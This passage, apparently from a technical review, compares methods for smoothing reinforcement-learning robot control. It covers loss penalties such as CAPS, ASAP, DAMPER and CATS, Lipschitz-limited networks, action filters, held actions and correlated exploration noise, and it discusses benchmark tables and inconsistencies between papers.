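In their own tests with SAC, Lee, Cao and colleagues found that CAPS cut the return on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from 13,060 to 10,126. Grad-CAPS kept the return at 13,092 but reduced the average change in action by only 10%, compared with 39% for CAPS. On Humanoid, Grad-CAPS raised the return from plain SAC's 7,530 to 8,014 and reduced the change in action by 34%. Across four Control Suite tasks and four algorithms, Grad-CAPS reduced the change in 12 of 16 combinations and increased it in the other four. Both losses had a weight of 1 throughout, which may not suit both equally well.

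### ASAP: charging for surprises

Kwak and Hwang criticise CAPS and L2C2 for using made-up neighbouring states, which the robot may never be able to reach. Their 2026 method, Action Smoothing by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States (ASAP), treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state.

ASAP gives the policy network a second output, which predicts the current action from the previous state. One loss term moves the prediction towards the action, and another moves the action towards the prediction. Because several states could follow the previous one, the prediction tends towards the average action over all of them. The loss therefore penalizes the policy for reacting to chance differences in the next state, but not for sharp changes in action that are predictable from the previous state. ASAP also adds the Grad-CAPS term to limit zigzags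 in the actions.

This design depends on randomness. If both the simulator and the policy were deterministic, each state could have only one successor, and the penalty would be zero with a perfect predictor. In practice, exploration noise and prediction errors keep the penalty nonzero.

Compared with the unregularised algorithms, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by 43.3% on average with PPO and by 27.9% with SAC. A large share of the reduction came from the Grad-CAPS term. On Walker with PPO, that term alone lowered the score from 1.764 to 0.541, and ASAP's own term lowered it further to 0.345 while the return rose from 2,659 to 3,128. On Hopper, ASAP's term lowered the score from 0.241 to 0.179, but the return fell from 2,963 to 2,691. Smoothing also improved precision on a simulated Franka arm, where the average distance between hand and target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm.

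### DAMPER: giving the return priority

A fixed weight lets the smoothing term lower the return whenever the two conflict. *DAMPER* starts from the plain temporal penalty and changes how its gradient enters the update. Let g_R be the gradient of the actor's usual loss and g_T the gradient of the temporal penalty. If they point in conflicting directions, so that their inner product is negative, DAMPER removes from g_T the component that opposes g_R:

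g_T − (g_R·g_T / ‖g_R‖²) · g_R

DAMPER then rescales what is left of the smoothing gradient g_T, because it is often too small to have much effect. A setting η between 0 and 1 controls the rescaling. At η = 0, DAMPER shrinks g_T if it is longer than g_R and otherwise leaves it unchanged. At η = 1, it scales g_T to the length of g_R.

Suppose g_R = (1, 0) and g_T = (−0.06, 0.08). Adding them gives (0.94, 0.08), which slows progress on the return. DAMPER removes the −0.06 component and gives (1, 0.08) at η = 0 or (1, 0.8) at η = 1. In the one-parameter tracking example, the whole smoothing gradient opposes the return once k is below 1, so DAMPER would stop at the ideal value of 1 instead of continuing to 0.68.

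On Hopper with TD3, adding the rescaled gradient without removing conflicts cut the return from 3,078 to 317 and produced a policy that was extremely smooth because it did very little.

But DAMPER doesn't protect the return completely. On the same task, the smoothness score fell from 3.061 to 0.240 and the return from 3,604 to 3,078. The proof guarantees only that one small step on one batch, with the critic held fixed, improves the critic's estimate, which may be wrong. It doesn't cover how a smoother policy explores over a whole training run.

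*DAMPER* also reports how long one training update takes on Hopper, relative to the plain algorithm:

| Method | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAPS | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| DAMPER (η = 0) | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| CAPS | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| ASAP | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| L2C2 | 2.80 | 4.45 |

These figures leave out the time the simulator needs, so whole training runs slow down less. None of these methods slows the trained policy.

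### Limits built into the network

Penalties only discourage abrupt responses, and only near the states the agent has visited. A limit on the network itself applies everywhere. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which can stretch a change by at most its largest singular value. Common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh add no stretching. *TACO* (2025), on acrobatic drone flight, gives every layer the same limit k, which holds the Lipschitz constant of a network with n layers to at most

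kⁿ · ‖K_i‖ · ‖K_o‖

where K_i and K_o are the matrices that rescale the observation and the action. Training calculates each layer's largest singular value after every update. Four layers with k = 1.5 allow an amplification of about 5 before rescaling, and four layers with k = 2 allow 16. The true constant is usually lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most.

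A strict limit on the policy's Lipschitz constant L prevents sharp switching, because the observation must change by at least 2/L for the action to go from −1 to +1. For L = 4, that is a change of 0.5. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) tested a limit of 4 on pendulum swing-up. The limited and unlimited policies performed about equally well without disturbances. When an adversary chose the worst possible sensor errors, the unlimited policy could not keep the pendulum upright, while the limited one let it wobble only slightly. Much tighter limits hurt performance, because the best swing-up policy switches abruptly and a very smooth network cannot approximate it.

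LipsNet, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the Lipschitz limit vary with the state. The network normalises its output using its own Jacobian, so the robot's computer has to calculate the Jacobian at every control step, as Ahn and colleagues point out. LipsNet++ (2025) instead penalises the size of the Jacobian during training, and adds a filter that uses the observations' frequencies to separate noise from motion. Lipschitz-constrained policies, which Chen, He and colleagues developed for humanoid walking in 2025, also use a gradient penalty during training. Such penalties take a lot of computation because training has to differentiate a derivative, but the trained policy runs without the gradient calculation.

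The spatial term of CAPS approximates these penalties with less computation. For small input noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared change in the output is about σ² times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. Penalising the difference between outputs at noisy inputs therefore penalises nearly the same quantity without computing the Jacobian.

The evidence for LipsNet on standard benchmarks is mixed. In Kwak and Hwang's SAC tests on Walker, LipsNet had a worse smoothness score than an ordinary network (0.915 compared with 0.823, where lower is smoother) and a lower return (3,942 compared with 4,476). When ASAP was added to both, LipsNet was smoother (0.485 compared with 0.578), but its return was slightly lower.

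### Whether a temporal penalty is enough

Designers usually pair a temporal penalty with a spatial one because they think a penalty along the robot's own motion cannot protect against noise in other directions. Ahn and colleagues challenged this view with Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness (CATS), which keeps the squared temporal penalty from CAPS, drops the spatial one and gradually raises the temporal penalty's weight during training.

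Their argument uses two averages, with μ for the policy's mean action:

- L_T is the average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖² over recorded steps from s to s′.
- L_S is the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖², where u and v are two states, drawn independently, that led to the same next state s′.

They prove that L_S ≤ 2L_T. Intuitively, if the actions at u and v must both be close to the action at s′, they must be close to each other.

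For the proof, fix s′ and let m be the average action over the states that lead to it. The average squared distance between μ(u) and μ(s′) equals the variance of μ(u) plus ‖m − μ(s′)‖². The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Averaging over all next states gives

L_T = ½L_S + average of ‖m − μ(s′)‖²

and the last term cannot be negative.

Suppose two states are equally likely to have led to s′, with actions 0.2 and 0.6, and the action at s′ is 0.5. The temporal penalty is (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05. If two of these preceding states are drawn independently, their actions differ by 0.4 half the time, so L_S is 0.4²/2 = 0.08, below the limit of 0.10.

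#### How much the proof covers

The bound applies only to pairs of states that can lead to the same next state, and few pairs in mechanical systems can. For example, a simulator might apply a random force between −1 and 1 newton to a 1 kg mass at 50 Hz, moving the mass at its old speed during each step. Two states can then lead to the same next state only if their speeds differ by at most 0.04 m/s and their positions differ by exactly the distance that offsets the speed difference over one step, which is at most 0.8 mm. The proof therefore does not restrict how the policy responds to a position error of 1 cm.

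Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not by itself imply spatial smoothness, but they hypothesise that nearby states often have overlapping next states. In one test, they ran 10,000 episodes per policy and collected states whose next states were close but not identical. On Hopper with PPO, the average squared difference between the actions at such states was 0.384 without smoothing and 0.006 with CATS. In another test, they added noise to the observations and measured how far the actions moved. Actions moved about as little with CATS as with several methods that use explicit spatial penalties, except on LunarLander with SAC.

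The measurements are more convincing than the theorem, but they do not show that spatial penalties are useless. On Walker with PPO, CATS was smoother than CAPS on clean observations (0.407 against 0.505). At the highest noise level, CAPS was smoother (0.961 against 1.116), though the confidence intervals overlap. In the other three noise tests, with SAC on Walker and both algorithms on Hopper, CATS was the smoothest at every level.

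When designers want very smooth control, a temporal penalty reduces return less than a spatial one. At moderate smoothness, temporal-only and spatial-only versions of CAPS earned similar returns on Hopper and Walker. As the researchers raised the penalty weights, the temporal version kept substantially more of its return. The temporal penalty restricts the policy only along the direction the robot moves, leaving it free to respond differently to states off that path.

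#### The comparison on five tasks

Ahn and colleagues trained each method ten times on five tasks with both PPO and SAC. CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63.2% on average, and by 91.3% on Ant with PPO. The table summarises their scores for all methods. A negative reduction means the method increased jitter on average.

| Method | Average reduction in smoothness score | Settings with lower return than no smoothing |
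|---|---|---|
| CATS | 63% | 0 of 10 |
| ASAP | 38% | 4 of 10 |
| LipsNet++ | 29% | 6 of 10 |
| Grad-CAPS | 28% | 4 of 10 |
| CAPS | 26% | 5 of 10 |
| L2C2 | −3% | 6 of 10 |

CATS lengthened training by 19.8%, while the other methods added between 28.6% and 83.5%. It also has only one weight to choose.

The zero in the last column partly reflects how the researchers chose that weight. They tried several settings for CATS and took the smoothest one whose return stayed within the plain algorithm's confidence interval. They tuned LipsNet++ the same way. For CAPS, Grad-CAPS, L2C2 and ASAP, they used settings that the ASAP project had collected, without retuning them for this comparison.

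#### What the gradual increase adds

CATS raises the weight linearly from zero to λ during training, using λ·k/K at step k of K, so the policy can first learn the task and then become smoother. Ahn and colleagues compared this ramp with two constant weights, λ and λ/2, the second being the ramp's average. Each cell gives the return and the smoothness score.

| Setting | No smoothing | Constant λ/2 | Constant λ | Ramp to λ |
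|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 1,411 / 1.464 | 3,024 / 0.163 | 2,973 / 0.124 | 2,973 / 0.127 |
| PPO, Hopper | 2,658 / 1.162 | 2,784 / 0.266 | 2,664 / 0.211 | 3,002 / 0.222 |
| PPO, Walker | 3,510 / 1.682 | 3,777 / 0.459 | 3,188 / 0.342 | 4,071 / 0.407 |
| SAC, Ant | 3,656 / 2.286 | 3,129 / 0.532 | 2,572 / 0.290 | 4,251 / 0.557 |
| SAC, Hopper | 2,656 / 1.507 | 2,807 / 0.314 | 2,893 / 0.262 | 3,046 / 0.259 |
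| SAC, Walker | 4,189 / 1.268 | 4,465 / 0.433 | 4,362 / 0.398 | 4,714 / 0.419 |

The ramp gave the highest return in five of the six settings. The clearest case is Ant with SAC, where both constant weights reduced the return and the ramp did not. In the other settings, the confidence intervals mostly overlap.

The ramp improves smoothness only slightly more than a constant weight does. On average over these six settings, the ramp lowered the score by 79%, and a constant weight of λ/2 lowered it by 77%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a temporal penalty with a well-chosen weight, an idea from 2020.

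### Why the benchmark tables disagree

Several of these papers report different results for the same methods on the same tasks, often with the same settings. The table shows how much each method changed the smoothness score relative to the plain algorithm in the same paper. Negative values mean smoother control. PAVE is Lee and colleagues' method for smoothing the critic.

| Method, algorithm and task | Kwak and Hwang | Lee and colleagues | *DAMPER* | Ahn and colleagues |
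|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAPS, SAC, Walker | −26% | −24% | −22% | −29% |
| ASAP, SAC, Walker | −30% | −26% | +2% | −37% |
| ASAP, TD3, LunarLander | – | +14% | −26% | – |
| L2C2, PPO, Hopper | −21% | – | – | +29% |
| L2C2, SAC, Walker | +4% | – | +21% | −15% |
| PAVE, TD3, Walker | – | −36% | +3% | – |

Only the Grad-CAPS result is consistent. In the tests of Lee and colleagues on LunarLander, ASAP made TD3 less smooth than it was with no smoothing method and lowered its return from 228 to 168. *DAMPER* used the same settings and code base and found that ASAP improved both smoothness and return. In the five tasks that Ahn and colleagues tested, L2C2 had a higher smoothness score than plain PPO on four, and LipsNet++ had a lower return than plain PPO on four.

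Chance explains part of this. The PAVE and DAMPER comparisons used five training runs per method, and the plain TD3 score on LunarLander was 1.809 with a standard deviation of 1.311, so a difference of 14% is weak evidence of a real effect.

A smoothness weight that suits one base algorithm can be far too weak for another. TD3 trains its actor directly on the critic's estimate, so the actor's gradient grows with the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the same smoothness weight ten times weaker relative to that gradient. PPO implementations commonly rescale their estimates first, which removes this effect. ASAP was originally tested with PPO and SAC, and Lee and colleagues used the same weights for TD3 as for SAC. Poor results with TD3 may therefore be due more to the weights than to the method.

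*DAMPER* shows how much tuning can change a ranking. Its baseline adds the squared temporal penalty to TD3 with a constant weight, and the researchers tried 20 weights on each task. On Ant, a weight of 0.75 gave a return of 5,486 and a score of 1.574, better on both measures than CAPS, Grad-CAPS, ASAP, L2C2 and PAVE. On Hopper, the best weight gave a score 30% below the best of those five methods, with a similar return. Choosing the best of 20 results favours the baseline, since the other methods had one setting each, but papers that introduce a new method often give it the same advantage. The tuned baseline's results agree with the constant-weight results for CATS, which come from a different research group.

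The people who test these methods have usually invented one of them. Kwak and Hwang worked on ASAP, PAVE and CATS, and each method did best in the paper that introduced it. PAVE had the lowest smoothness score on all six TD3 tasks in its own paper. When the DAMPER researchers ran PAVE with its published settings, it beat the other existing methods on only two of those tasks.

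## Filters, held actions and other changes between policy and motor

A designer can also leave the policy alone and change what happens to its commands on the way to the motor. The obvious change is a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. The simplest kind is the exponential filter, which *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) used on a real skid-steer loader:

u_t = β·u_{t−1} + (1 − β)·a_t

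Here a_t is the policy's output, u_t is the command the machine receives, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the filter. When the policy's output rises steadily, the command lags it by β/(1 − β) steps. The table shows this lag for a policy that acts 50 times a second, along with the fraction of an oscillation's amplitude that passes through the filter.

| β | Lag | 1 Hz | 10 Hz | 25 Hz |
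|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 ms | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 20 ms | 98% | 52% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 80 ms | 87% | 19% | 11% |

*Learning Robust, Agile, Natural Legged Locomotion Skills in the Wild* (2023) used β = 0.2 on a legged robot's joint targets and reported much smoother motion. A filter this light adds little delay, but at 50 Hz it passes two thirds of the fastest tremor. Removing most of the tremor requires a heavier filter, which delays the command by several control steps.

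### Filters added after training

In the one-dimensional tracking task, the rule a = s closes the gap in one step. With an exponential filter of β = 0.8 applied to its actions, a starting gap of 1 overshoots to −0.48, and the point then oscillates around its goal with an amplitude that shrinks by about 11% per step. With a moving average over the last five actions instead, the gap overshoots to −0.81 and the oscillations grow until the actions reach their limits.

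In 2020, Mysore and colleagues tried filtering the commands of a trained network in this task. A median filter and an exponential filter caused some overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which takes a weighted average of a fixed number of recent commands, caused a complete loss of control. They had tuned the filters to work well with a PID controller, and they concluded that neural networks behave fundamentally differently from classical controllers. A simpler explanation is that a controller tuned for a machine without lag may not tolerate the lag that a filter adds, since the linear rule fails in much the same ways without a neural network.

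Later tests on real machines went better. In *Sim2Dust*, Orsula, Geist and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to drive a small rover over basalt gravel, acting 25 times a second, and filtered its velocity commands. The table gives the rover's average distance from a moving target at three target speeds, and its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) relative to the unfiltered policy.

| Filter | 5 cm/s | 15 cm/s | 25 cm/s | Jerk |
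|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 cm | 3.3 cm | 3.6 cm | 100% |
| Moving average, 5 steps | 2.2 cm | 3.7 cm | 4.2 cm | 33% |
| Butterworth, 2.5 Hz cutoff | 2.8 cm | 4.3 cm | 4.9 cm | 39% |
| Savitzky-Golay, 9 steps | 2.6 cm | 5.0 cm | 64.9 cm | 30% |

The moving average delays commands by two steps, or 80 milliseconds. The policy probably tolerated this because Orsula and colleagues had trained it with random action delays of up to 120 milliseconds. They blame lag for the failure of the Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a curve to recent commands. Lag may not be the whole reason, because the rover stayed within 5 cm of its target on average with their Butterworth filter, which delays slowly changing commands by about 160 milliseconds. A Savitzky-Golay filter has about the same delay when its output is taken from the middle of its nine-step window.

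The loader is another counterexample to the 2020 test results. Its controller worked on the real machine without a filter, and adding one improved its behaviour. A filter added after training can therefore work, but the policy must tolerate some delay.

### Filters inside the training loop

If the filter is present during training, the policy can learn to allow for the lag. However, the filter's output depends on its previous output, while reinforcement learning normally assumes that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what follows (the Markov assumption). With β = 0.8, an action of zero produces a command of 0.4 if the last filtered command was 0.5, and −0.4 if it was −0.5. An agent that does not observe the last filtered command sees the same action in the same state have opposite effects.

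Adding the last filtered command to the observation solves this for an exponential filter. Many robot policies receive their own previous action, but this is only a partial substitute. Earlier actions, which the agent does not see, have a combined weight of 4% in the next command at β = 0.2 and 64% at β = 0.8.

In preliminary tests, Mysore and colleagues found that agents could fail to learn at all with a filter whose history they did not observe. Letting them observe the history helped on simple tasks but not on the drone, probably because its dynamics are more complex.

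Filtering has worked better on legged robots. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) trained a two-legged robot with a 4 Hz Butterworth filter on the policy's output. Without the filter, a policy still learned to jump in place, but it jittered and reached a lower return. Raising the weight on the smoothness rewards is an alternative, but too high a weight easily teaches the robot to stand still. The researchers kept those rewards alongside the filter because the robot can still oscillate at frequencies the filter passes.

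An ideal simulated motor produces any torque instantly, and policies exploit this with jerky motions that real motors cannot reproduce. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) used a filter that imitated the response of real motors, and the trained policies moved smoothly enough to run directly on the robot. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) also filters the actions before they reach the joint controllers. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) trained a cart-pole controller with a filter and describes the filter as critical for protecting the laboratory equipment.

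The flight controller in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* does not need the extra observation, because the filter sits between its two networks and the second network receives the filtered pitch-rate command as an ordinary input. These projects show that training with a filter is workable, although a drone that has to correct its rotation within milliseconds can tolerate less lag than a walking robot.

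### Commanding positions, velocities or increments

The policy can also command something other than torque. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, the policy sets target angles for 53 joints 50 times a second. Each target is the joint's standing angle plus 0.5·a radians. A low-level controller then computes the torque 200 times a second:

torque = K_p · (target − angle) − K_d · speed

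The stiffness K_p sets how hard the joint pulls towards its target, and K_d adds damping. If the action jumps from −1 to 1, the target moves by one radian. Unless the motor reaches its limit, the torque immediately jumps by 100 newton-metres at a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, or by 20 at a stiffness of 20. Low stiffness makes the jump smaller but does not spread it over time. It also slows the joint. With an inertia of 0.2 kg·m², reducing the stiffness from 100 to 20 lowers the joint's natural frequency from 3.6 to 1.6 Hz.

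Each action can instead shift the previous target by a small amount. With a maximum shift of 0.02 radians, a policy that alternates between its extremes moves the target back and forth by only 0.02 radians. But moving the target by one radian then takes at least 50 steps, or one second at 50 Hz. If the reward doesn't penalize effort, the best policy may still be bang-bang in the increments, but the target then moves at its maximum speed instead of jumping.

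#### A comparison on a real arm

In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of command on a Franka arm with a wrist camera. They trained ten PPO policies per kind in simulation, then ran selected ones on the real arm at 25 Hz. The tasks were to pick up a block and to push it as far as possible. The table gives medians, except for the number of successful picks.

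| Command | Successful picks | Picking time | Jerk, picking (m/s³) | Distance pushed | Jerk, pushing (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 12 of 12 | 3.58 s | 16.0 | 0.405 m | 14.3 |
| Joint position increment | 12 of 12 | 2.12 s | 52.6 | 0.104 m | 24.4 |
| Hand pose increment | 5 of 12 | 14.78 s | 26.9 | 0.050 m | 60.3 |
| Hand pose velocity | 0 of 12 | 8.98 s | 24.6 | 0.000 m | 24.9 |

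In simulation, all four had succeeded in at least 98% of picks. Hand commands need an extra calculation to convert them into joint angles, and Azimi and colleagues suspect that small errors in the robot model and abrupt joint targets caused the failures.

Joint velocity gave the smoothest motion, but the picking test probably exaggerates its advantage. Along the same path, jerk grows with the cube of speed. The arm finished the pick 1.7 times as fast with joint position increments, which could by itself raise the jerk by a factor of 4.8, more than the measured 3.3. The researchers had also scaled the velocity commands down to a fifth of their simulated value, but not the position increments. The pushing test is better evidence, because velocity commands moved the block farthest with the lowest jerk, although the arm also collided more often. Joint velocity also had the lowest jerk in simulation,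 where its commands were not scaled down.

Azimi and colleagues attribute the result to the joint integrating velocity commands into positions, which filters out fast changes. This explanation fits absolute position targets better than the position increments they tested. Those increments start from the measured joint angle, so the first torque after a new command is K_p·c·a minus damping, where c is the command scale. For velocity commands, it is K_v·c·a minus damping, where K_v is the velocity gain. In both cases, a jump in the action immediately causes a jump in torque. With the scales used for real picking, 0.06 for position increments and 0.20 for velocity commands, the position increments cause a larger jump only if K_p is more than about 3.3 times K_v.

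Gains and scales may therefore matter as much as the type of command. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) similarly found an important difference in scale between interfaces that share the label "position action". Azimi and colleagues had to lower the stiffness of their position controller to reduce vibration. They tried torque commands only informally and found them harder to train and unstable in simulation.

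### Holding an action

Filtering makes changes in the action more gradual, whereas holding each action for several steps makes them less frequent. If a 50 Hz policy holds every action for four steps, its fastest oscillation falls from 25 to 6.25 Hz. Holding actions longer also makes them easier for the critic to distinguish, but the robot may have to wait up to 80 milliseconds to respond to something new.

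Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in *TAAC*, avoided the fixed wait by letting the agent decide at every step whether to repeat its previous action. The actor proposes a new action, and the critic rates both. The probability of taking the new one is

exp(Q_new/α) / (exp(Q_new/α) + exp(Q_old/α))

where α sets how random the choice is. With α = 0.1, the agent takes the new action 73% of the time if the critic rates it 0.1 higher, and 52% of the time if it rates it 0.01 higher. After training, the agent takes the more probable option.

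The temporally abstract actor-critic (TAAC) method was compared with versions of SAC on 14 tasks. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best method on each task scores 1.

| Method | All 14 tasks | Four locomotion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New action at every step | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Every action held for 3 or 5 steps | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Agent chooses the duration in advance | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Agent decides at every step (TAAC) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

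Repetition helped most where rewards were hard to find, because repeating a random action carries the agent farther than taking a series of unrelated ones. Fixed repetition hurt performance on locomotion tasks, and TAAC gained almost nothing on them. The simulators for those tasks already hold each action for four or five simulation steps.

An agent that chooses in advance how long to hold an action reacts as slowly as one with a fixed hold of the same length. TAAC can respond at the next step, provided that its critic rates a new action above the previous one. Its trained agents repeated their previous action on 1% to 89% of steps, depending on the task. These figures do not measure smoothness, since an agent that alternates between ten steps of full left and ten of full right repeats its action 90% of the time.

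#### Policy inertia

Chen and colleagues developed a related method for discrete actions. The agent keeps its previous action with probability μ and otherwise draws one from an ordinary policy. A second network sets μ from the state and the previous action. If the ordinary policy picked at random among five actions, a constant μ of 0.75 would reduce switching from 80% to 20% of steps. It would also delay a necessary change by three steps on average, so μ has to fall when the agent needs to react.

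In an overtaking task, the trained network set μ high when the ordinary policy proposed a needless lane change and low when the car had to change lanes. Forcing μ to stay above a large minimum reduced switching further but also lowered the return.

Chen and colleagues prove that some value of μ always gives no more switching and no lower return than the ordinary policy. This guarantee is weak, because μ = 0 satisfies it by leaving the policy unchanged. Their experiments are more convincing, because the method substantially reduced switching while keeping returns similar on four driving tasks and four Atari games.

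#### Action chunks

Policies that learn by imitation often commit to a sequence of actions, called a chunk. In the experiments in *ODE Policy* (2026), each policy predicted eight actions at 20 Hz and carried out all of them before its next observation, so a disturbance could go undetected for 0.4 seconds. Unlike a held action, a chunk can contain a smooth movement, but the command can still jump where two chunks meet.

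The type of command determines how a disturbance during a chunk affects the robot's path. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) distinguishes targets that the policy fixes when it predicts the chunk from "delta" targets, which start from the pose the robot has just reached. If someone pushes the arm 2 cm sideways, fixed targets bring it back to the planned path, while delta targets leave the rest of the path shifted by 2 cm.

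### Networks with built-in smoothing

A filter can also be part of the policy network. LipsNet++ filters the observations, while Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, built the filter into individual neurons. Each of these neurons has a hidden value x that follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

dx/dt = f · (g − x)

The value x moves toward g at a rate set by f. If f and g stay constant, x covers 63% of the distance in time 1/f. A small f gives strong smoothing and a long delay. The network computes f and g from the neuron's inputs, so it can learn to smooth heavily in some states and react quickly in others. Two extra terms in the actor's loss encourage small values of f and g.

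Wang and colleagues tested the network on a simulated car that had to change lanes twice with noisy readings. At the highest noise level, the average change between consecutive actions fell from 0.964 with an ordinary network to 0.176, and the return rose from −3.09 to −0.93. LipsNet came fairly close, with 0.221 and −1.11.

The gains on simulated robots were smaller. On Walker, at the lower of two noise levels, the average change fell from 1.21 to 0.94. The size of this drop is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists 0.73 with an identical return. Training also takes two to three times as long as with an ordinary network, because the program needs six iterations each time it solves the equation.

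Putting the filter inside the policy avoids part of the Markov problem, because the critic evaluates the network's final output, which is the action the robot carries out. But the network's hidden values also affect later actions, and the critic does not receive them as input. Training updates start these values from zero, while the running policy carries them over from the previous step, so the network trains under slightly different conditions from those in which it acts.

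### Smoother exploration

Some shaking during training comes from exploration noise that the algorithm draws afresh at every step. Correlated noise instead keeps part of its previous value:

n_t = ρ·n_{t−1} + √(1 − ρ²)·σ·ε_t

Here ε_t is fresh standard normal noise, and the standard deviation of the correlated noise stays at σ for any ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.9, the average squared change from one step to the next is a tenth of that for independent noise. If the command sets a velocity, noise with ρ = 0.9 also makes the robot explore farther, typically carrying it about 4.4 times as far over a long period as independent noise of the same size.

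*Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) achieves a similar effect by filtering a planner's random noise before adding it to the average action. The filter passes a share f_c/√(f² + f_c²) of the noise at frequency f, where f_c is the cutoff. A 2 Hz cutoff would pass 97% of the noise at 0.5 Hz but only 10% at 20 Hz.

Smoother exploration protects a real robot's motors and gears during learning, but does not by itself make the final policy smooth. If the policy's mean action has become a binary step around the goal, the action can still flip from one extreme to the other without exploration noise. Chen and colleagues therefore treat shaky exploration and oscillation after training as separate problems.

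### Which fault each change addresses

Filtering works well against fast oscillation but much less well against slow switching. When a torque command reverses at every step of a 50 Hz policy, an exponential filter with β = 0.8 cuts the motor's heating by about 99%. When a bang-bang policy switches once a second, the same filter cuts heating by only 18%, and the filtered command still spends 68% of its time within 0.05 of a limit.

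Holding actions limits how often the command can switch, but each switch can still be as large as before. Adding increments to the previous target limits the size of each change, but the target can still reach its limit and stay there. Lowering stiffness reduces the torque that an extreme position command produces, but also slows the joint. None of these changes gives the agent a reason to use less effort. If a policy saturates because the reward doesn't penalize effort, the designer has to add an effort penalty or narrow the action limits.
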